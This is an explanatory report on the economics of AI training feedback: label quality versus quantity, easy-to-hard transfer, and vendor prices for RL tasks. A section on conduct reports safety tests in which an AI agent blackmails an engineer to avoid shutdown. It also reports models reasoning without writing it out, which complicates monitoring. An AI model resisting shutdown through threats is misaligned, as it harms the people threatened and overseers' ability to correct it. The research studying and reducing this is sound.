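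A weaker or cheaper model can also be a better teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests, and Raoof and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch with agents. In *Hint Tuning*, models learned more from their own solutions than from DeepSeek-R1's, perhaps because imitating R1 meant adopting a new style and new methods at once. A developer that buys demonstrations from the most capable source may therefore get better answers that make worse training data.

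Small sets can also be expensive. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), researchers usually generate many long solutions with a strong model and then discard most of them. The finished set may have 1,000 examples, but the developer has paid for many more. Skipping the selection to save money is risky because adding uncurated data can make a model's reasoning worse.

AI is reducing some of the cost of quality control, as well as the cost of producing more examples. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) describes a way to find difficult and varied solutions without generating them in full. It identifies difficult examples from their first 100 tokens and similar ones from their first 1,000. On medical and math tests with two small models, this method beat existing selection methods by up to 1.7% while using tokens 91% more efficiently.

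### Should a strong model write answers or judge them?

A developer can use a strong model to write demonstrations or to compare a weaker model's answers. Sharma and colleagues compared the two uses on the same set of prompts. They trained one model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. They trained a second the same way on 10% of the prompts, then used the other 90% for preference training, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two answers. They trained a third only to imitate GPT-4's answers.

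GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For most of the starting models, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat preference training for all of them. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. Experiments with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

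This evidence is stronger because the setup favored preferences. The same model, with the same instructions, supplied the preferences and judged the final test. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weak model to write the demonstrations and a strong one to judge the comparisons.

They explain the result with a simulation in which a model has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile, and the student's around the 40th. A judge can pick the better of two student answers, but if both are mediocre, training reinforces a mediocre answer. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves it directly to the teacher's level. Half a million comparisons didn't make up for the lack of good answers.

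The starting model mattered more than whose answers the judge compared. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of the time after training on comparisons of its own answers and 68.5% after training on comparisons of Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% of the time after training on its own and 47.6% after training on Mistral's.

AI comparisons are not necessarily cheaper than demonstrations either, because the judge has to read two answers. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, writing a 400-token answer to a short prompt costs about 0.4 cents. Comparing two such answers in both orders, with a brief reason each time, costs about 0.5 cents. Human comparisons are usually cheaper than human demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that preferences work well in human feedback because contractors find it hard to write excellent answers in large numbers but can recognize them.

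That exception matters to the most advanced labs. A company training the strongest model in a field has no better model to imitate, and its experts may not be able to write better answers than the model does. If they can't, the company has to train the model on judgments of the model's own work. The argument for buying demonstrations instead of preferences is therefore strongest for developers trying to catch up.

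### Filtering preferences before adding more

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied quantity and quality together. They collected 40 million preference comparisons from public datasets, kept 26 million after filtering, and then trained eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

The filtering had two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labeled others using the checked ones as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, found comparisons where it disagreed with people, and looked for more like them. After eight rounds, they had about a million comparisons. In the second stage, they automatically kept comparisons whose labels agreed with the resulting reward model and had language models relabel the rest. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked labels and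 used it as another filter.

On an early version of the data with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding filtered comparisons kept improving it, with the largest gains in the second stage, which had most of the data. Quality and quantity were complements, since more data helped little unless it was filtered. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of the data, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

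The discarded comparisons were useful too. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% across seven tests. When the researchers also used discarded comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the average rose to 88.6%. The original labels were evidently wrong often enough that reversing them improved the data. The errors were therefore systematic, since reversing purely random labels would gain nothing.

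To find out what made the filtering work, Liu and colleagues compared methods in the first round. Filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples improved the result from their labels by 0.9 points, so a small amount of human work also made the models' labels more useful.

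How annotators worked mattered even more than whether humans were involved at all. The starting model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that choosing a different sample could make. The gain increased to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain. It reached 3.2 points when they followed detailed instructions and used search engines, code and other AI models. A developer that pays for more human labels without giving annotators time and tools might gain almost nothing.

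These comparisons used language models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers suspect that weak judges were one reason AI-only filtering helped so little. Current models might do better. The experiment covered one round of a longer process, so the individual gains don't add up to the final result.

### What scale can and can't fix

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unfiltered comparisons can be useful. The researchers trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 15 million comparisons that nobody had labeled for the purpose. They took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and treated the one with more net votes as better.

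The effect of more data depended on what the test measured. All the models kept getting better at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the question. On tests with a known right answer, such as math and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, the 7-billion one improved only on some, and the smallest didn't improve on any. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help models of any size.

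The models may still have been learning about subjective quality, because some of the test labels favored long or heavily formatted answers while the models were giving less weight to length. After the researchers adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. They conclude that better annotation will improve results in subjective areas more than additional data of this kind. These areas overlap with work that is hard to judge, but some of that work, such as a research plan that only an expert can assess, isn't a matter of taste.

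More data did correct one systematic error. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer was better, but only 57% when the shorter one was. It had learned to favor longer answers. With more data, its accuracy rose steadily when the shorter answer was better and did not fall when the longer one was. The error came from the model rather than the votes, which included enough wins for shorter answers to correct it. More data would not have helped if the longer answer had always won the vote.

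Even with unpaid labels, the source mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single site averaged 84.4% on the RewardBench test with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. Choosing the site was also a kind of filtering, which may be why a large volume of data helped here when it had not for Liu and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on smaller preference datasets, which resembles the mixed regime of many cheap labels followed by fewer, better ones. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy with and without the Stack Exchange stage.

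| Comparisons in the second stage | Judging math answers, without and with the first stage | Predicting people's choices, without and with the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 69.9%, 77.2% | 64.8%, 66.7% |
| About 100,000 | 72.8%, 78.2% | 65.1%, 66.9% |
| About 800,000 | 79.4%, 83.0% | 68.1%, 68.9% |

On both tests, a model trained with the cheap first stage and 7,000 further comparisons did better than one trained on 100,000 comparisons alone. The benefit was smaller when the second dataset was very large, as expected if the two kinds of data partly replace each other. It was also much smaller for people's choices than for math, so free votes are a better substitute for paid labels when there is a right answer.

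### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A developer can also get more from a budget by buying the same kind of label on better-chosen examples. If a reward model already predicts that answer A will beat answer B 99% of the time, paying someone to confirm it adds little. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, score the value of a comparison as

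$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that A wins. An even match scores 0.25 and a 99% favorite scores about 0.01. Their method works like a chess tournament in which players with similar records meet. After each round of comparisons, it updates the scores and pairs the items whose outcome is most uncertain.

In a simulation with 100 items, this method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. That saving of about 86% reduces labeling costs as much as cutting the price of each label to a seventh, without changing who does the judging.

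Real training would probably save less than the simulation. The simulated judges' errors followed a known formula, and the task was to rank 100 fixed items, while a reward model has to score answers it has never seen. People also disagree most on close matches, so the most informative comparisons may need several opinions each. The developer also has to wait for each batch's labels, because it uses them to choose the next batch.

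### Where the next dollar should go

The experiments don't support a general preference for more labels or better ones. The table lists the conditions that favor each, covering label quality, the model and the task.

| Condition | Best use of the next dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random, and a cheap label costs less than $(2q-1)^2$ of an accurate one | More cheap labels | The error arithmetic |
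| The labeler repeats the same mistakes | True labels on a sample, to measure and correct them | Dong and colleagues |
| The budget is too small for training on cheap labels to level off | More cheap labels | Mallen and Belrose |
| Cheap labels have stopped helping, and accurate ones are few | Accurate labels, used after the cheap ones | Mallen and Belrose; Wang and colleagues |
| A large model already has the skill and has to learn what the developer wants | A small, carefully chosen set | Mallen and Belrose; *LIMO* |
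| A small model is learning a complex skill from a suitable teacher | More demonstrations from good sources | Guha and colleagues |
| Training repeats the same few sources | New sources, even if each looks slightly worse alone | Raoof and colleagues |
| A stronger model can write the answers | Its demonstrations, before its preferences | Sharma and colleagues |
| The developer has millions of unfiltered comparisons | Careful human checks, then more filtered data | Liu and colleagues |
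| The task has a right answer, and the reward model is large | More comparisons from a good source | Wang and colleagues |
| Quality is a matter of judgment, and more data has stopped helping | Better instructions, tools and time for annotators | Liu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |

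## Do labels on easy tasks teach a model to do hard ones?

Most of those fine-tuning experiments compared better and worse labels on the same tasks. A developer could also train only on tasks that are easy to judge and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. If it does, labels on easy tasks are a good substitute for labels on hard ones, and the developer has little reason to spend leftover money on harder supervision.

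Labels on easy tasks could be enough because a large model may already have the knowledge for hard ones and only need to learn what the developer wants. A third-grade question might teach that as well as a college one. But easy tasks can lack the part that makes hard ones hard, so a model can learn to add up invoices without learning to recognize a fraudulent one.

### Easy questions and hard tests

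The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 easy questions to learn from, then tested it on hard ones. The questions covered school and college science, grade-school math and trivia that requires combining several facts. The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, including grade level, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and how poorly smaller models did. The questions that were hardest by one measure were often not the hardest by another.

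For each measure, they calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the model could get from easy ones:

$$\frac{\text{score with easy examples} - \text{score with none}}{\text{score with hard examples} - \text{score with none}}$$

If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. In the actual tests, they usually recovered between 70% and 100%.

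In the main test, the model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt, far too few to teach college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim that it learned entirely new skills.

They also found that if a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the money on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. On one set of science and math questions, easy labels also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Actual price differences can be far larger than two to one, so hard labels would be a poor use of money for questions like these.

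Training on easier questions helped less the further they were from college level. High school questions prepared the model for college questions about as well as college questions did. Eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade questions recovered 57%. That is still impressive for third-grade science, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before.

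### Training a grader on easy problems

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model trained to grade solutions to easy problems might generalize to hard problems better than a model trained to solve them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition math problems with five levels of difficulty. They used solutions only for levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard problems without answers. They trained a model to solve problems and a reward model to predict whether each step of a solution is correct.

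Weighting the solver's attempts by the grader's scores gave better answers than a majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. A grader also helped in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6% of interview-level problems when it gave one answer to each. When a grader trained on the same introductory problems chose the best of 16 answers, the figure rose to 10.7%.

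Sun and colleagues then used the math grader as the reward in RL, including on hard problems. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 test problems.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating easy solutions, then RL with the easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

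The last model beat the previous best RL result, 33.0%, which came from training on data from all levels. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. The gain on hard ones, from 14.9% to 16.0%, is about three more problems out of roughly 260.

Training on solutions at all difficulty levels didn't help with the hard problems either. Easy labels can match hard ones because they teach the model a lot, or because the model is too weak to learn much from either. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that easy labels teach the model much, unless hard labels clearly improve it.

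### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a related case, in which a developer has only unreliable labels for hard tasks. They used a small model in place of an unreliable human supervisor. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model's accuracy moved from the small model's level toward the level it would have reached with true labels.

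On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Another version of the training objective also rewarded the student for favoring its own confident answers over the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Results were worse on the other two tasks. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the weakest teachers and exceeded 40% only when teacher and student were closer in ability. Recovery was only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. That task is the closest of the three to open-ended work, because it involves judging whole answers to users' requests.

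As with other cheap labels, a teacher's predictable errors do more harm than random ones, because the student learns them. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's label into each prompt, so the student could copy it. Recovery on the language tasks then fell from about 20% to almost nothing. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and by a training objective that encourages it to fit the teacher's errors.

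An appendix to the OpenAI paper contains a direct test of easy-to-hard transfer in chess. The researchers trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more on the scale used for players. They tried several cutoffs for easy puzzles, between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles rated up to about 1,500. On the hard puzzles, they did no better than the same models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Since the labels were correct, teacher errors can't explain this. Easy puzzles apparently didn't teach the deeper calculation that hard ones require.

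### Why RL needs tasks the model sometimes fails

In RL, tasks can also be too easy to teach anything, since some attempts have to score higher than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the average for its group. If attempt $i$ gets the reward $r_i$ and the average is $\bar r$, training reinforces the attempt in proportion to

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

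Suppose two of eight attempts pass, where a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so each attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

If the model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both successes and failures is

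$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 90% of the time and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. The chance is the same at success rates of 1% and 99%, but as the model improves, the hard task moves toward the useful middle range while the easy one moves toward certain success.

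In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested what this means for a developer that can afford only a tenth of the available tasks. They had each model try each of 7,473 grade-school math problems five times, ranked the problems by success rate, and trained the model on a different tenth in each run. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
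|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest problems had mixed results, compared with 34% on the hardest. But training on the hardest problems beat training on a random selection by only one to five points. Avoiding very easy problems mattered much more than finding the hardest ones. More of the problems were difficult for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and training it on even the easiest tenth produced a gain of 36.5 points, compared with 40.3 for the hardest tenth.

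The method is also less useful for reducing the number of labels needed than it seems. Pikus and colleagues ranked the problems by marking every attempt against a known answer, so they already had the labels they were supposedly deciding whether to collect. A developer without answers would need another sign of difficulty, such as disagreement between the model's attempts.

Another test used 15 questions from the AIME competition to check whether training on harder problems helps with much harder ones. Given eight attempts at each question, the original Qwen3-4B solved five (33.3%), and the version trained on the hardest tenth of problems solved six (40.0%). A difference of one question is almost no evidence of transfer.

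These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. A model that learns from worked examples can learn from an easy one even if it would have answered correctly anyway, but in GRPO, a task that the model always solves has no effect on training. RL therefore gives developers a reason to keep buying harder tasks, but those tasks aren't necessarily harder to supervise. Every problem in this experiment had a numerical answer that software could check.

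### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

The evidence that easy labels teach a model to do hard tasks is strongest when the model already has the relevant knowledge and the question has a right answer. In that case, a developer can reasonably buy easy labels, even if labeling the hard tasks would take a specialist. A grader trained on easy problems can also replace some expert checking of moderately harder problems of the same kind. Easy labels help much less reliably when the hard task requires something that the easy ones don't, as in chess.

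Open-ended work often has this problem. Practice on math and programming should improve the parts of a research plan that resemble checkable tasks, such as calculating a sample size or writing the analysis code. But the plan's value may depend mostly on whether the experiment is worth running, and a model gets no feedback on that from math problems.

The available evidence suggests that skill doesn't fully carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, though none of it isolates the effect. Strong models trained on weaker models' labels recovered little of the performance gap on ChatGPT preferences. Training on more Stack Exchange votes improved reward models on questions with right answers but not on matters of taste, and METR's findings suggest a similar gap between checkable and open-ended work. If skill carried over fully, models should be improving about as fast on open-ended tasks as on checkable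 ones. Partial carry-over is still plausible, since better reasoning and fewer factual errors help with almost any task.

The elasticity of substitution between easy and hard labels, $s$, therefore probably varies by task. It is likely high for college science questions and low for choosing research projects. A developer could sensibly stop buying hard labels for science questions and spend the savings on hard labels for choosing research projects.

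### Good conduct is a separate problem

Evidence about math or science may not apply to conduct, which concerns what a model does with its abilities. A model can know that blackmail is wrong and still commit it in a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, describes their attempt to correct this kind of failure. In their tests, an AI agent faces a fictional dilemma in which it can reach its goal by unethical means, such as threatening to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

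The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using instructions that encouraged the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning. Training on these answers without the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

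However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations. The model had learned to behave well in a particular kind of dilemma. This can be worse than a visible failure, because the developer can no longer use the test to detect a problem that remains elsewhere.

Training on data less similar to the tests worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. In these conversations, the assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehavior on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on the audits.

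The quality of the answers made most of the difference. Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In one experiment, training on other distant material (documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later RL.

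Reducing the dataset from 85 million tokens to 3 million saves little money. At Claude Opus 5.5's current price, writing the final text would cost about $1,700 for the larger set and $60 for the smaller one. The main expense was the researchers' work on the principles and on many versions of the data. Adding more test-like examples was a poor substitute for that work.

It is uncertain how far even principled training generalizes. Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' success doesn't rule out this wider pattern, because they experimented mainly on older, smaller models and could audit only a limited range of situations.

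What a model learns from labels can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, before fine-tuning their behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents had been used. A developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone how training will generalize.

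This is a reason to be cautious about automated fixes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misconduct without losing capabilities. To find out whether such a fix works beyond the behavior it targets, a developer needs to test the model in situations that weren't used to choose the fix.

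### How to tell without an answer key

All of the studies of skill used reliable answers to hard questions to test whether easy training had worked. A developer that stops buying hard labels entirely can't run that test. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people can't answer reliably however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific ones.

Testing takes far fewer labels than training. By the same calculation as for an audit, about 384 examples are enough to measure a score near 50% to within five points. If each takes a specialist an hour at $100, they cost $38,400. To find out how much better the easy-trained model could be, the developer also has to train a second model on hard labels. Hase and colleagues used 160 examples for some of their comparisons, and labeling that many would cost another $16,000. A developer with a $1 million labeling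 budget could run this pilot for about 5% of it.

The developer has to keep test labels out of training decisions. Burns and colleagues found that using true answers to choose when to stop training raised recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. They call this cheating, because a developer in the situation they were imitating wouldn't have those answers. A developer who can buy some hard labels, though, should consider using one set to guide training and another for the final test.

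If even specialists can't judge a task reliably, the developer has to use less direct evidence. It can train on several levels of difficulty, measure how quickly carry-over declines on tasks that people can still judge, and extrapolate. Hase and colleagues found such a decline, from about 100% to 74% and then 57%, but the chess results show that gains can disappear at higher levels. For some work, such as business strategy, the developer can wait for real outcomes, though these arrive slowly and depend partly on luck.

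To check a model's conduct, a developer can use audits that differ as much as possible from the training material. Reading the model's written reasoning may also help, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The interpretability team is therefore also developing ways to monitor models' internal activity. To tell whether these methods work, a developer still needs some cases in which it knows what the model was doing.

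## What do labs pay for a training task, and why?

A developer that wants feedback on harder tasks can pay contractors by the hour to judge a model's answers, or it can buy finished RL tasks. A task costs far more than a label, but as with a rubric, its cost is spread over many attempts. If a model attempts a $1,000 task 320 times, each score costs about $3.

### Who sells feedback

Vendors come from several trades. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a researcher at Scale AI explains that Mercor and Handshake started as recruiting companies, while Scale AI grew out of a network of crowd workers. Newer vendors make synthetic data, or sell material from an industry they already know, such as film. The researcher says every vendor has to choose between full-time specialists and a crowd. Specialists do better work, but a vendor can expand a crowd much faster and then has to find out which workers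 are good.

Other companies build environments, the software that tasks run in. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of these companies in January, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The older data vendors now sell environments too, and in July Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune, in which Mercor's chief executive had invested (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

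Training tasks have few large buyers, so losing one can hurt a supplier. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor hopes to depend less on the labs by selling to ordinary companies, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that both groups draw on the same network of experts. If sales to those companies grow, labs will have more competition for experts' time.

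An order also reveals something about the buyer's plans. Kourabi and Patel report that when Meta took over much of Scale AI, several rival labs mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Confidentiality is one reason labs build tasks themselves. People who spoke to Barber and Denain also mentioned avoiding vendors' margins and having better in-house expertise in some subjects, such as AI research.

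The labs buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete on price, and that OpenAI uses fewer vendors while building its own team of human experts. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive purchases. According to tomwong001 in *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese labs often prefer to build environments themselves because they find vendors' work relatively poor.

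### How vendors charge

Hourly work is the simplest to price, though rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly pay that platforms advertise for roles open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Within each category of work, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the gap must reflect different jobs within a category, since law, medicine and finance would include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

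Vendors usually base the price of a finished task on what an expert would earn for similar work and how long the task takes. Huxiu reports that they then add the cost of writing the scoring criteria, building the environment and finding errors. Environments often have their own price. The table gives the main figures, with yuan converted at about 6.8 to the dollar.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Source |
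|---|---|---|
| One RL task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| A working replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| A good replica of complex software such as Slack | Around $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| A record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | Huxiu, November 2026 |
| A work scenario with every step recorded, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu, November 2026 |

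Labs sometimes pay millions for environments that clone business software like Salesforce, according to andersonbcdefg's *Don't build an RL environment startup*. But one such environment can support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 replica of Slack adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 of them, and a $20,000 website adds $100 if it supports 200. Coding tasks more often have their own environments, because a code repository is cheap to set up.

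Contracts for environments and tasks are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, such a contract would pay for 300 to 500 tasks.

The price also depends on who else can buy the task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. An exclusive sale therefore earns the vendor about the same revenue as four or five non-exclusive sales. The premium makes sense for a lab only if keeping the task from rivals is worth at least three to four times the non-exclusive price.

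A Mercor vice president told Huxiu that a lab and a vendor sometimes design a dataset for that lab alone, while other datasets go to several buyers who share the cost of the experts' time. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes similar standardized datasets. Sharing could make hard supervision much cheaper. If a rubric takes $4,000 of a specialist's work, five labs can share it for $800 each, plus the vendor's margin, but none of them gains an advantage over the other four.

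### How much reaches the expert

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. 茄子 reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At a 33% margin, a task in the common price range of $200 to $2,000 would pay for 1.3 to 13 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, if it had no other direct costs. A $20,000 task would pay for more than three weeks of full-time work.

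Suppose a specialist spends four hours writing a task and its grader, and another spends two hours solving it without seeing the answer. Including $100 for the task's share of the environment's cost, the task costs $700 to make, so a vendor with Mercor's margin would charge about $1,050. A lab that hired the same people directly could save up to $350, but it would have to recruit and manage them.

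Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It could get there by raising prices, selling the same material more often, or automating some of its own work. If it only raised prices, the $1,050 task would cost about $1,300 in 2027 and $1,600 in 2030, with no additional expert work. The other two changes wouldn't necessarily make tasks more expensive.

Far less of the money may reach the worker when vendors subcontract. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and paid a regional firm 30 yuan per item. The regional firm paid 12 to 15 yuan to middlemen, who recruited university students and paid them 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 cents) per item, or 3% to 6% of what the developer paid.

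This account describes only one order, probably an extreme one, but it shows that a buyer can pay for expert feedback and receive a few minutes of a student's time. The price of an item therefore isn't a reliable measure of the judgment that went into it.

### Why a cheap task can be a false economy

Labs have a reason to pay for good tasks that is unrelated to experts' wages. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025) that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the developer has enough of the other. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks for software engineering, so they stood to gain if labs paid more.

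Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt. Models were writing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the most advanced tasks, and the length was growing about fivefold per year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, which xAI charged for its model Grok 4, on the grounds that a lab could otherwise sell the same computing capacity to customers. With 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, one training run costs

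$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task. Labs also reuse tasks in later experiments and training runs. Assuming that each task is useful five times, the total is $2,400. At the shorter length of 100,000 tokens, it would be $480, which is why the post called it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task even in 2025.

According to the post, if a lab is going to spend $2,400 on computing, saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little difference to the total. The table shows how much more useful a $1,000 task has to be than a $100 task to justify its price.

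| Computing per task | Total with a $100 task | Total with a $1,000 task | How useful the $1,000 task must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $110 | $1,010 | 9.2 times as useful |
| $100 | $200 | $1,100 | 5.5 times |
| $480 | $580 | $1,480 | 2.6 times |
| $2,400 | $2,500 | $3,400 | 1.4 times |

If a lab spends $2,400 on computing for a task, paying $1,000 for the task instead of $100 is worthwhile if the more expensive task is at least 40% better. That seems likely when the $100 task has a grader that a model can exploit. If the lab spends only $10 on computing, the $100 task would usually be the better buy.

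The argument doesn't say exactly how much to spend, though. Let $c$ be the computing cost per task and $d$ the price of the task, and suppose that a 1% higher price makes a task about $\varepsilon$ percent more useful. A developer that gets the most out of a fixed budget for both should choose

$$d = c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Spending as much on the task as on computing is right only if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which means that doubling the price makes a task 41% more useful. If doubling the price makes it only 15% more useful, the best price is $600, and at 7% it is about $270. Erdil and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and the case for very expensive tasks depends on it. A $2,400 task isn't necessarily a good buy just because a $100 task is a bad one. The formula also ignores variety, which is a reason to buy more, cheaper tasks.

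The computing cost is uncertain too. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) puts it at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. API prices include a profit, so a lab's own cost is lower. If it is a third of the API price, the $2,400 estimate falls to $800, but the same calculation at GPT-6 Astra's current price of $50 per million tokens gives $8,000.

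### Did prices reach a few thousand dollars?

Mechanize also predicted in its post that within about a year, labs would favor quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

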